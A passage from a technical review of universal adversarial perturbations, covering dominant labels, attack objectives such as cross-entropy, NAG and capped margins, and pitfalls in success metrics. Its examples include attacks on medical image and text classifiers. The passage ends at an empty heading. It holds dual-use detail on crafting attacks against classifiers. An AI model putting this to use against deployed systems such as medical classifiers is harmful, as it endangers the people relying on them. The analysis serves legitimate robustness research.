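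In the paper's next experiment, a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" was added to a photograph. The logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. This led to the slogan that universal perturbations are features and images behave like noise to them. For an untargeted universal perturbation, the sum's logits also correlated more with the perturbation's than with the photograph's, but the difference was smaller. For per-input perturbations, they correlated more with the photograph's, even though the label was wrong. A per-input perturbation works only in combination with its own image, so there is no reason for many of them to produce the same label.

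*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with another measure. It applies softmax to a layer's activations and computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the early layers of a ResNet50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the entropy of the perturbed images dropped sharply and stayed close to that of the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in all seven of their convolutional networks, though their perturbations were targeted.

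They also used this observation to build a defence, fine-tuning each network to correctly classify images altered to have low entropy, without using any universal perturbations. The average targeted success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy dropped by about two percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation, because removing the network's reliance on a few strong features nearly eliminated the effect. It isn't conclusive, since training on altered images can make a network more robust for other reasons.

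Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied these features in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They made targeted perturbations for ten broad categories of ImageNet pictures and tested small patches of each perturbation separately. The most effective patches were ones a person could recognise, such as a bird or the head of a cat. The universal perturbations also kept part of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas per-input perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels.

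One perturbation can contain features of several classes. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025), DenseNet-121 assigns a whole perturbation to the class "safe" but assigns crops from it to "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Lee and colleagues use such crops as substitute training images, so their attack needs no photographs. The attack changed 89.95% of labels on average across five convolutional networks. It relies on the dominant-label effect, but they cite earlier work for that effect and don't report how many images went to each label.

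### Are some labels easier to imitate?

Vadillo and colleagues followed three quantities while their algorithm built each perturbation: the fooling rate, the share of inputs misclassified as the dominant label, and the classifier's confidence that the perturbation itself belonged to that label. During the first pass through the training clips, the average correlations were:

- 0.79 between the fooling rate and the classifier's confidence in the perturbation
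- 0.87 between the fooling rate and the share of inputs with the dominant label
- 0.91 between that share and the confidence

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any quantities that rise steadily during a search will correlate with one another. A second experiment by Vadillo and colleagues avoids this problem. They searched for a perturbation that the classifier would confidently assign to a chosen class when given no other input. They ran 100 searches for each of the 12 classes, with the same budget of 0.1, and then added the resulting perturbations to real clips.

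The perturbations worked as universal attacks even though they were made without using any clips. Those for "left" changed 32.6% of labels on average and those for "unknown" changed 30.3%, not far below the 37.9% of the real universal attack. The other ten classes ranged from 16.9% for "yes" to 25.5% for "up". For every class, 83% to 96% of the misclassified clips received the label that the perturbation imitated.

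So an imitation of one class is enough to move many inputs to it, and it works best for the classes that dominate untargeted attacks. Even "up", the exception among the ten original runs, ranks third. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the network is more sensitive to the patterns of some classes, and that the classes it is most sensitive to become dominant. An untargeted search would then find these classes because they produce the most errors within its budget. Why training leaves a network more sensitive to "left" than to "right" remains unexplained.

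### Boundaries that face the same way

Another explanation concerns the boundaries between classes. For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which points toward the nearest boundary. They scaled these perturbations to the same length, collected them in a matrix, and computed its singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, ordered by how much of the collection each accounts for. If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions, no small group of singular vectors would stand out. On CaffeNet, a few accounted for much more than the rest.

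They then picked a random combination of the first 100 singular vectors, scaled it to an $L_2$ length of 2,000 and added it to new images. This perturbation changed the labels of nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same length. They estimate that a random perturbation would need to be about ten times as long to change a typical image's label. The boundaries around different images evidently have directions in common. This explains why universal perturbations exist, but not why they send most inputs to the same label.

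Vadillo and colleagues repeated the test on speech and added a check of which labels these directions lead to. They found no shared directions in the raw sound waves, so they used the features that their classifier computes from the sound, which compactly describe the frequencies in each short stretch. In these features, even random perturbations concentrate in a few directions, so the concentration alone proves little. But the directions from adversarial perturbations work better as attacks. At a length typical of the universal perturbations, the first 50 singular vectors from adversarial perturbations changed 56.3% of labels on average, compared with 18.7% for the first 50 from random perturbations.

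The labels were mostly the familiar ones:

| Share of errors that went to "left" or "unknown" | Adversarial singular vectors | Random singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 84% of the first 50 | 32% of the first 50 |
| More than 70% | not given | 2% of the first 50 |
| More than 80% | 62% of the first 50 | not given |

Each singular vector summarises perturbations computed for single inputs, yet most of the vectors lead to the labels that dominate under universal attacks. The concentration on these labels must therefore already be present in how the boundaries lie around ordinary clips, and the universal search only exploits it.

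This is compatible with the feature explanation, and in a linear classifier the two explanations coincide. The shortest way across the boundary from class $k$ to class $d$ is along $w_d - w_k$. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5 when both lead to $d$, and 0 when they have no class in common. When many inputs have $d$ as their nearest wrong class, their smallest perturbations all contain $w_d$, and the differing $w_k$ terms largely average out, leaving a vector along $w_d$. This is also the most efficient direction for making the classifier label the perturbation itself as $d$.

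### Neural collapse

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, connect dominant labels with neural collapse. Late in the training of many classifiers, the features of images in the same class, measured at the last layer before the logits, cluster increasingly tightly around their average. Ye and colleagues reasoned that if images of a class have nearly the same features, a perturbation that moves the features of one image should move those of the rest. Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features at that layer, using no labels.

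Ye and colleagues report a dominance ratio, the share of all perturbed images that receive the most frequent label, or one of the most frequent few. The table gives this ratio for nine ImageNet networks with a budget of 10/255. The last three are versions of DeiT, a vision transformer, which relates patches of the image through attention instead of convolution. Ye and colleagues identify the labels by number, and the names come from ImageNet's standard list.

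| Network | Fooling rate | Top label's share | Top five labels' share | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% | Pillow |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% | Brain coral |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% | Brain coral |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% | Brain coral |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% | Bubble |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% | Theatre curtain |
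| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% | Spider web |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% | Strainer |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% | Umbrella |

In all nine cases, the top label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. Several of these labels are for things with a texture or a repeated pattern. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture may imitate such things more easily than it can imitate an object with a definite outline.

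AlexNet is the most important exception. The attack changed the label of almost every image, but only about a third of the images received the most common new label, so a universal perturbation can fool a network on nearly all images without sending most of them to the same label. On ResNet50, half the images received the top label and 83% received one of the top three. In terms of the linear model, these networks probably have several classes with similarly large shifts.

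A weaker attack can also leave the labels more spread out. In a small student replication by Waris Radji, a universal perturbation changed the label that a 20-class VGG-11 network gave to 56% of images. A few of the new labels were especially common, but many images moved to a related class, for example from cat to dog. If the perturbation changes the class scores only slightly compared with the original label's lead over the other classes, only a class that already had a close score can replace it.

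Neural collapse accounts well for Ye and colleagues' finding that a single training image per class is almost enough. Using 1,000 images instead of 50,000 lowered the fooling rate by less than one percentage point on each of six convolutional networks. But collapse within a class explains only why a perturbation affects different images of cats similarly. It doesn't explain why images of cats and trucks end up with the same label.

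Ye and colleagues also found that the features of perturbed images bunch together even more tightly than those of the original images. To measure this, they grouped the perturbed images by their new labels, so on VGG16 one group contained 93% of the images and the other groups were tiny. Tighter bunching is nearly the same thing as a dominant label, so this finding describes the effect more than it explains it. A stronger test would compare the same network early and late in training, before and after the collapse, but Ye and colleagues attacked only fully trained networks.

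Their targeted attacks support the idea that the dominant label is the easiest to imitate. On VGG16, "brain coral" was a better target than any of ten randomly chosen classes. Their own attack reached it on 93.7% of images, compared with 73% to 84% for the others. The gap was wider for an earlier attack, which reached "brain coral" on 91.4% of images and the others on 24% to 82%.

### Transformers and text classifiers

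The DeiT results show that dominant labels aren't limited to convolutional networks. The top label's share is lower than on the VGG networks, but the attack also changed fewer labels. Dividing the top label's share by the fooling rate gives roughly 93% for DeiT-B, 84% for DeiT-Ti and 76% for DeiT-S, compared with 36% for AlexNet and 53% for ResNet50. The DeiT evidence covers only three sizes of one design, attacked with one objective in a single 2022 paper.

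Newer work on transformers has concentrated on targeted attacks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests a targeted universal attack on networks for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. Across five targets, the attack succeeded on 90% to 98% of images with the transformer ViT and 87% to 96% with Swin, another transformer. The choice of target mattered much more on five convolutional networks, where "bicycle" succeeded on 85% to 96% of images but "road" on only 15% to 27%. If easy targets become the dominant labels in untargeted attacks, any one of these five labels is less likely to dominate the others on the two transformers. But this is a guess based on targeted attacks, and the DeiT figures point the other way.

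For text, the attacker inserts the same sequence of words into every input, and the budget is the number of words. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) tested an untargeted version on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. One task was to sort news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. In every listed run, with one, two, five or ten inserted words, the dominant label was Sci/Tech. Inserting the single word "abandonware" at the start of each article cut accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, and inserting ten words cut it to 25.0%.

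If a perturbation makes the classifier label every article Sci/Tech, accuracy is 25%, because a quarter of the articles really are about science and technology. Behjati and colleagues call this the minimum possible accuracy, but it is the minimum only when every article gets the same label. A perturbation that made the classifier mislabel every article would bring accuracy to zero. Under the attack, accuracy fell almost exactly to 25%, which suggests that the classifier labeled nearly every article Sci/Tech.

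Here too, the dominant label was the easiest target. When Behjati and colleagues chose the target label and inserted one word, accuracy fell to 55.7% when the target was Sci/Tech, but only to between 79% and 85% when it was one of the other three labels. They suggest that technical words are so rare in other kinds of news that one is enough to mislead the classifier. The feature explanation is easiest to see here, because anyone can read the inserted words and tell which class they belong to.

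Later text attacks mostly follow *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which searches for words that produce a specific prediction when inserted into the input. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, apply this method to a classifier of film reviews. Putting "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 91% to 9%, and "vividly thought-provoking captivating" had about the same effect on negative ones. Adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews only to 38%, so the search made the attack much stronger, though it still used words that express the target class. Each attack had a set target and was tested only on reviews with the opposite label, so we can't tell from these results which label an untargeted search would have favoured.

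## Can a different objective prevent the concentration on one label?

A perturbation that makes a classifier label most pictures as dogs leaves pictures of dogs correctly labeled, so a dominant label limits how many inputs an untargeted attack can fool. Changing the attack can change which label dominates, but there is much less evidence that any objective has removed the dominance.

### What one more fooled input is worth

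A universal attack averages its loss over many inputs, so a large gain on one input can outweigh a setback on another. Suppose a two-class classifier labels a dog picture and a cat picture correctly, each with a probability of 0.90. A perturbation then makes "dog" the dominant label, raising the dog picture's probability of "dog" to 0.99 and lowering the cat picture's probability of "cat" to 0.01.

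The table shows how much these changes improve three objectives: untargeted cross-entropy, the margin capped at zero, and $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the clean image. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) minimises the third. The last two columns show what the attack could gain next by pushing the dog picture across the boundary or by pushing the cat picture still further.

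| Objective | Dog picture, 0.90 → 0.99 | Cat picture, 0.90 → 0.01 | Next: dog picture, 0.99 → 0.40 | Next: cat picture, 0.01 → 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.10 | +4.50 | +0.91 | +2.30 |
| Margin capped at 0 | −2.40 | +2.20 | +4.60 | 0 |
| $-\log(1-p)$, minimised | −2.30 | +2.29 | +4.09 | +0.01 |

Under cross-entropy, the dog picture's loss can fall by at most 0.11, its clean value, however certain the classifier becomes, while the cat picture's loss can rise without limit. Making the cat picture even more wrong raises the average loss more than twice as much as fooling the dog picture, although it doesn't change the predicted label.

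The other two objectives reverse this preference. With two classes, the loss from *NAG* equals $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where the margin $M$ is the wrong label's logit minus the original label's. Minimising this loss is a smooth version of maximising the margin capped at zero. The loss puts weight $p$ on the original label's logit, where cross-entropy puts $1-p$. An input that the attack has not moved therefore gets nearly full weight, and its loss grows without limit as the classifier becomes more certain of the original label.

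Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, attack a classifier of handwritten digits without using its gradients. They use a capped margin to avoid spending effort on images that the attack already causes the classifier to mislabel. They build a separate perturbation for the images of each chosen digit, such as 4, so whichever wrong label dominates, almost none of the attacked images had it to begin with. Their experiment therefore has no equivalent of the dog picture.

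These incentives are probably not the main cause of dominance. The 2016 algorithm skips any image whose label has already changed, so there is no benefit to pushing that image further. The speech version that Vadillo and colleagues used is even stricter and accepts a step only if it raises the fooling rate on the training clips. Both algorithms still produce dominant labels.

An objective also can't do much about a shift that every input shares. In a linear classifier, the objective can affect only which class has the largest shift and how many inputs move to that class. Inputs already in that class always stay there.

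Failing to fool one class also lowers the fooling rate less when there are many classes. If the classes are equally common and every input ends up with the same label, the fooling rate is 75% with four classes, 91.7% with twelve and 99.9% with a thousand. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, even an objective that counted errors perfectly would do little to discourage a dominant label.

### Forbidding the favourite label

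Vadillo and colleagues tried to keep particular labels from dominating their speech attack by banning those labels in the search steps, rather than by adding a term to a loss. For each clip, the algorithm normally looks for the smallest change that moves it across the nearest decision boundary. With the ban, it ignores the boundaries of the banned labels and rejects any step that gives the current clip a banned label.

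They made ten perturbations with no ban, ten with "left" banned and ten with both "left" and "unknown" banned. The table includes the share of errors that went to each perturbation's most common wrong label, averaged over the ten published results.

| Banned labels | Dominant labels | Average share of errors with the top label | Mean fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "left", "unknown" or both in nine runs, "up" in one | 82.5% | 37.94% |
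| "left" | "unknown" in nine runs, "up" in one | 89.3% | 34.90% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" in seven runs, "right" in two, "go" in one | 86.3% | 33.75% |

Each time a label was banned, another became the most common error, and the errors were at least as concentrated as before. The increase in concentration is partly due to two of the original runs, in which "left" and "unknown" had split most of the errors. In one run with "left" banned, 20% of the errors still went to "left", because the ban applied only to the clip being processed at each step, while the step also affected other clips.

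Both bans lowered the fooling rate by a statistically significant amount, but the difference between them was not significant. This fits the idea that the search normally finds the easiest labels to reach, and finds harder ones when those are banned.

Vadillo and colleagues also suggest that preventing dominant labels could make attacks stronger, since the fooling rate among inputs of the dominant class is practically zero. Their experiment doesn't test this suggestion, although its results seem to contradict it. Each time they banned a dominant label, another label replaced it, and clips of that class then kept their original label. A test would require a perturbation with no dominant label.

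Their figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. Without any ban, the mean fooling rate was 41.68% on clips outside the dominant classes. If a perturbation could fool the dominant-class clips as often, without fooling fewer of the others, the overall rate would rise by about 3.7 points. The bans lowered the fooling rate by 3.0 and 4.2 points, so an attack that avoided dominance with a similar loss would gain little or nothing.

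### Six losses in the same attack

In their comparison of universal attacks, Weng and colleagues tested six untargeted losses with the same training images, optimiser and perturbation budget (10/255). They used each loss both to optimise a single perturbation directly and to train a generator that takes an image and produces a perturbation specific to it. The table gives the average fooling rate, in percent, on three convolutional ImageNet networks for attacks trained on 20,000 ImageNet images.

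| Loss | One perturbation, optimised directly | Generator that receives the image |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between clean and perturbed logits | 96.11 | 95.59 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 94.21 | 98.95 |
| Cross-entropy of the change in the output | 94.20 | 98.49 |
| Size of the hidden-layer activations | 89.97 | 92.18 |
| Capped margin | 88.25 | 97.91 |
| Cross-entropy of the least-likely class | 87.93 | 87.77 |

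The capped margin did worse than cross-entropy when the attack optimised one perturbation directly, the opposite of what one would expect from the dog and cat pictures. A possible reason is that the cap stops the search once it has fooled the training images by a set margin, and some of those narrow successes don't carry over to new images. In support of this, when Weng and colleagues trained on photographs from another dataset, COCO, and tested on ImageNet, the capped margin's fooling rate fell to 77.50%, while cross-entropy still reached 93.27%. Extra reward for inputs that are already fooled may therefore help the attack work on new images, even though it doesn't help fool the remaining training inputs.

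The least-likely class can differ from image to image, so that loss may require a single perturbation to send images to many different labels. Of the six losses, it is the closest to one that discourages dominance, and it had the lowest fooling rate. But it also came last with the generator, which can give each image its own perturbation, so the problem is probably that its targets are too far away, as Weng and colleagues argue in comparing it with losses that push toward the nearest boundary.

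The ranking of the objectives changes only partly with the generator. Cross-entropy moves to first place, the cosine drops from first to fourth, and the capped margin gains almost ten points. This kind of generator doesn't have to find one shift that works for every image, so a loss that works poorly for a universal perturbation can work well for the generator.

None of these figures measures how the new labels were distributed. A perturbation with a fooling rate of 96% could have made the classifier label nearly all the images "brain coral" or spread them over hundreds of classes.

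Weng and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations look different when made with different losses, but very similar when made with the same loss on ImageNet and COCO. The loss may therefore influence which class's features the search converges on, though this evidence is indirect.

When the target was fixed, the loss made little difference. Perturbations for the target "goose" were made on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, a relative form of cross-entropy and the margin, then given alone to another network, DenseNet-121. The logits for the cross-entropy perturbation had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 with those for the other two. Perturbations made on different networks had much lower correlations. Across eight targets and three networks, the average targeted success rates of the three losses were all between 76.6% and 78.1%. This suggests that once the label is chosen, the network largely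 determines the pattern that imitates it.

### Does dominance come from the loss at all?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the cosine objective, argue that dominance is a natural result of the optimisation and "not necessarily subject to the loss choice". Their evidence includes a second version of their loss, which makes the perturbed image's logits as similar as possible to those of the perturbation alone. This version directly optimises for the perturbation to outweigh the image, whereas the standard version only pushes the perturbed image's logits away from those of the clean image.

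If dominance depended on asking for it, the second version should have been the stronger attack. Instead it did worse on four of five convolutional networks:

| Network | Fooling rate, away from the clean image | Fooling rate, toward the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| VGG19 | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| ResNet152 | 90.2% | 80.2% |

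Combining the two versions also worked less well than using the standard one alone. So the perturbation comes to outweigh the image even when no term in the objective rewards this, and adding such a term doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues saw broadly the same behaviour in an attack that only increases the network's hidden activations, though the network's response to the perturbed image was somewhat less similar to its response to the perturbation alone, especially in the last few layers.

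These results support the claim that dominance can arise under very different losses. They don't rule out a loss that would prevent it, because neither cosine version was designed to spread the labels. The fooling rates in the table also don't show whether one version produced a weaker concentration than the other. Zhang and colleagues' single-class experiment showed that the choice of training images also affects which label dominates.

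### Rewarding variety

*NAG* comes closest to rewarding variety directly. Mopuri and colleagues train a generator that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation, so each new draw gives a different one. They add a diversity term to the loss $-\log(1-p)$. This term rewards a large cosine distance between the classifier's output probabilities for the same image under two different generated perturbations.

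Mopuri and colleagues then counted how many labels it takes to cover 95% of the predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For VGG-F, a small convolutional network, it took 257 labels, compared with 173 for the 2016 algorithm. A classifier that labelled every clean image correctly would need 950. They conclude that a few labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maypole", still dominate slightly, but far less than before.

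This conclusion is doubtful because the figure of 257 comes from a histogram averaged over ten perturbations. If each perturbation sent most images to its own dominant label, the average would still look varied. The diversity term encourages that outcome, because the cosine distance is largest when one perturbation makes the classifier certain of "otter" and another makes it certain of "dome", and both could do so for every image.

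The number of labels needed to cover 95% of the images is also a poor measure of dominance, because it depends mainly on the less common labels. Suppose one label receives 60% of the images and 400 others receive 0.1% each. Covering 95% of the images then takes 351 labels, more than Mopuri and colleagues found, even though one label receives most of the images.

They also varied the weight of the diversity term, in an attack on ResNet-50:

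| Weight of the diversity term | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

They read this as a trade-off between fooling and variety, but the count may also rise because more images keep their original labels, which cover all thousand classes. The share of images whose label the attack fails to change rises from 11% in the first row to 24% in the last, which would increase the count even if the fooled images were just as concentrated as before. This objection applies less to the VGG-F comparison, where the two attacks had almost the same fooling rate.

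To discourage a dominant label, an objective would have to compare many images under the same perturbation. The diversity term doesn't do this, because it compares one image under two perturbations. An objective could instead reward the entropy of the classifier's average output over a batch of images. This entropy is zero when the classifier assigns every image to the same class with certainty, and reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when the average is spread evenly over all $K$ classes. The attack would still need its usual loss, since the average output over clean images from many classes already has high entropy. None of the attacks described here includes such a term, so how much it would lower the fooling rate is unknown.

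### Letting the perturbation depend on the input or its class

A generator that receives the image can avoid a shared shift, because it can push a cat toward "dog" and a dog toward "truck". Weng and colleagues still call such attacks universal, since one trained generator works for every image. Under the definition used here, its output is a per-input perturbation, so its high fooling rates don't show that a single fixed pattern could avoid a dominant label. The classifier's labels for the perturbed images may not vary much either, because nothing in the generator's loss prevents it from adding a similar pattern to every image.

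Class-selective attacks keep one fixed perturbation but choose which inputs it should affect. Weng and colleagues describe a loss for moving the images of one class, or of several chosen classes, to a target while leaving the rest alone:

$$\alpha\,L_t(X_s) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(X_{ns})$$

The attack minimises this sum, where $X_s$ contains images of the selected classes and $X_{ns}$ contains all the others. The term $L_t$ has two capped margins, one that moves a selected image out of its original class and one that moves it into the target class. The cross-entropy term penalises any change to the labels of the other images. The attack is meant to attract less suspicion than one that disrupts every class.

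The loss thus controls which images change label, but it makes their new labels more concentrated because the attacker has chosen a single target. When such an attack succeeds, it shows that a deep network can respond to the same pattern differently depending on the image's class. A perturbation without a dominant label would have to exploit these differences to send different classes to different labels.

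### What recent attacks report

It is unclear whether the newer attacks prevent this concentration, because their papers report other measurements. DM-UAP, the 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, still maximises average cross-entropy, with the classifier's own clean predictions as labels. It adds two steps before each update of the perturbation. It slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the network more certain of those labels, then adjusts the training images for the same purpose. The perturbation has to overcome this added certainty, which makes it work better on new images and other networks. With only 500 training images, DM-UAP's average fooling rate across five networks, including transfers between them, was about 12 points higher than that of the best earlier attack.

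The adjustments also reduce the loss on the unperturbed images, so an image of the dominant class can subtract even less from the average. If these incentives affect which labels the perturbed images receive, DM-UAP should be at least as prone to dominance as earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues' results can't confirm this because they report only fooling rates, including for perturbations made on transformers and tested on convolutional networks.

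The evolutionary attack in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) would be an even better test. It doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't need a surrogate loss. It scores each candidate perturbation on the share of images it makes the classifier get wrong, minus a penalty if the perturbation is too large. It then combines and randomly alters the best candidates to produce the next generation. Every error counts the same, so pushing an already misclassified image further past the decision boundary doesn't raise the score. If this attack also produced a dominant label, the extra reward that cross-entropy gives for such pushing could not be the reason.

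After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the perturbation lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies, the size of the perturbation and the classifier's confidence in the correct labels, but not which wrong labels the images received. Counting those labels would not require running the classifier again, because measuring accuracy already produces a label for every perturbed image.

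## How can a high success rate hide inputs that the attack never moved?

A universal perturbation that makes a classifier label every picture as a dog doesn't change the labels of the dogs. Some papers count the dog pictures as successes, some count them as failures, and some leave them out. In a two-class problem, the same perturbation can score 100% or 50% depending on that choice.

### One label for every input

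If a classifier with $K$ equally common classes labels every clean input correctly, and a perturbation makes it label every input $t$, the targeted success rate is 100%, whether or not inputs of class $t$ are included in the rate. The fooling rate is $1 - 1/K$, because the label changes for every input except those of class $t$.

| Number of classes | Targeted success | Fooling rate | Fooling rate within class $t$ | Fooling rate within each other class |
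|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |

On a ten-class problem, the perturbation can have a fooling rate of 90% because it fools the classifier on every input outside class $t$ and on none inside it. A reader who sees only the overall rate might attribute the failures to a few resistant inputs scattered across the classes. A perturbation that made the classifier choose labels at random would also have a fooling rate of about 90%, but its rate would be about 90% within every class. Accuracy under attack is 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either.

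The dog pictures still get the right label, but that label is no longer useful because the attack has reduced the share of pictures labelled "dog" that are actually dogs from 100% to $1/K$.

### What doing nothing scores

A perturbation of zero has a fooling rate of zero, but its targeted success rate is the share of counted inputs that the classifier already labels $t$. If all inputs count and the classes are equally common, that share is 50% for the accurate two-class classifier, 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. It rises to 95% if 95% of the inputs belong to class $t$.

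Let $s$ be the share of inputs that already have the target label, and suppose they all keep it. If the attack moves a share $r$ of the other inputs to $t$, its score over all inputs is

$$R = s + (1-s)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{R-s}{1-s}$$

A score of 97% means that the attack moved 94% of the other inputs if $s$ is 0.5, but only 40% of them if $s$ is 0.95.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, count every image but also state this baseline. They attacked networks that classify retinal scans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. On the skin photographs, the baseline was about 65% for the target nevus (an ordinary mole) and about 10% for melanoma. The attack on the Inception V3 network had a success rate of 93.3% for nevus and 94.4% for melanoma. Of the 3,015 test images, 2,016 show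 nevi and 335 show melanomas. If all the images of the target class kept that label, the attack moved 80% of the other images to nevus and 94% of them to melanoma.

The baseline matters even more for low scores. An attack that aimed to make another network, VGG16, label every retinal scan as normal scored 32.4%. A quarter of the scans were already normal, so the attack moved only about 10% of the others. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* tests perturbations computed from everyday photographs. Most of its targeted attacks scored above 90%, but one group, aimed at melanoma on a ResNet50, scored about 10%. Random noise scored about the same, so these attacks failed completely.

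The baseline can also differ between training and test images. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked networks that sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. One perturbation, built from the training images, made the smaller network label 68.1% of the training images and 74.0% of the test images as COVID-19. Part of that gap arises because COVID-19 cases make up 31 of the 231 test images but only 152 of the 13,569 training images. If we again assume that these cases all kept their label, leaving them out gives about 68% for training and 70% for test, which reduces the gap from six points to two.

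The baseline hardly matters when there are a thousand classes. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) also counts every image, including those of the target class. Each class has only ten of the 10,000 ImageNet test images, so leaving out the target class's ten could change a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Random perturbations scored below 1%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same rule gives a baseline of about 10%.

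A fooling rate above zero is weak evidence that an attack works, because random noise also changes some labels. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that random noise within a budget of 10/255 changed 8.4% to 12.9% of the labels on six convolutional ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues used the same budget to make universal perturbations from ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-50, and these changed 10.5% to 12.8% of the labels on one adversarially trained version of the network. Noise might have changed fewer labels on that version, but we can't tell how much the attack achieved without measuring the effect of noise there.

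### Which inputs to count

Real classifiers make mistakes on clean inputs, so the inputs that belong to class $t$ aren't exactly those the classifier already labels $t$. Suppose the inputs are 50 cats and 50 dogs, and the attack's target is "dog".

| True class | Labelled cat before | Labelled dog before | Labelled cat after | Labelled dog after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 45 | 5 | 18 | 32 |
| Dog | 10 | 40 | 2 | 48 |

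Suppose also that no picture moved from "dog" to "cat". The perturbation then moved 27 cats and 8 dogs to "dog".

Weng and colleagues exclude inputs whose true class is the target class. That leaves the 50 cats. After the attack, the classifier labels 32 of them "dog", for a success rate of 64%. It already labeled five of those 32 "dog" before the attack, so an attack that changed nothing would score 10%.

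*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) instead excludes inputs that the classifier already labels as the target, whatever their true class. The attack moved 35 of the remaining 55 pictures to the target label, so the score is again 64%. An attack that did nothing would now score zero, but eight of the 35 successes are pictures of dogs whose wrong labels the attack corrected.

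One can avoid both problems by counting only the 45 cats that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The attack moved 27 of them, or 60%.

For untargeted attacks, Willmott et al. and Vadillo et al. count all inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, including those from any class that later becomes dominant. In the example, there are 85 such pictures, and the classifier mislabelled 27 of them after the attack.

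| Measure | Inputs counted | Score | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | All 100 pictures | 80% | 45% |
| Targeted success | The 50 cats | 64% | 10% |
| Targeted success | The 55 pictures not already labelled dog | 64% | 0% |
| Targeted success | The 45 cats first labelled correctly | 60% | 0% |
| Fooling rate | All 100 pictures | 35% | 0% |
| Fooling rate | The 85 pictures first labelled correctly | 32% | 0% |

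The fooling rate over all the pictures is 35%, but accuracy fell by only 19 points, from 85% to 66%. The fooling rate includes the eight corrections, even though they improve accuracy. It leaves out the five cats that the classifier mislabeled as dogs both before and after the attack. With more than two classes, an input that moves from one wrong label to another also raises the fooling rate without affecting accuracy.

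*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* argues that a fooling rate should reflect how much the perturbation changes the output, so that an inaccurate classifier whose predictions never change would correctly count as stable. This argument is sound for measuring stability, but not for measuring how much harm the attack does. The three ImageNet networks that Hirano and Takemoto attacked were wrong on 25% to 29% of clean test images, and a perturbation could change the predictions on all of those images without causing any new errors.

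A metric's name doesn't always show what it measures. In their COVID-19 paper, Hirano and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of images that don't receive their true label, which is the misclassification rate. Their smaller network has a test accuracy of 92.6%, so by that definition it should score about 7.4% without any perturbation. But they report a score of only 0.4% under weak random noise, or one image out of 231. This suggests they compared the predictions on perturbed images with the predictions on clean images instead of the true labels.

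### Rates within each class

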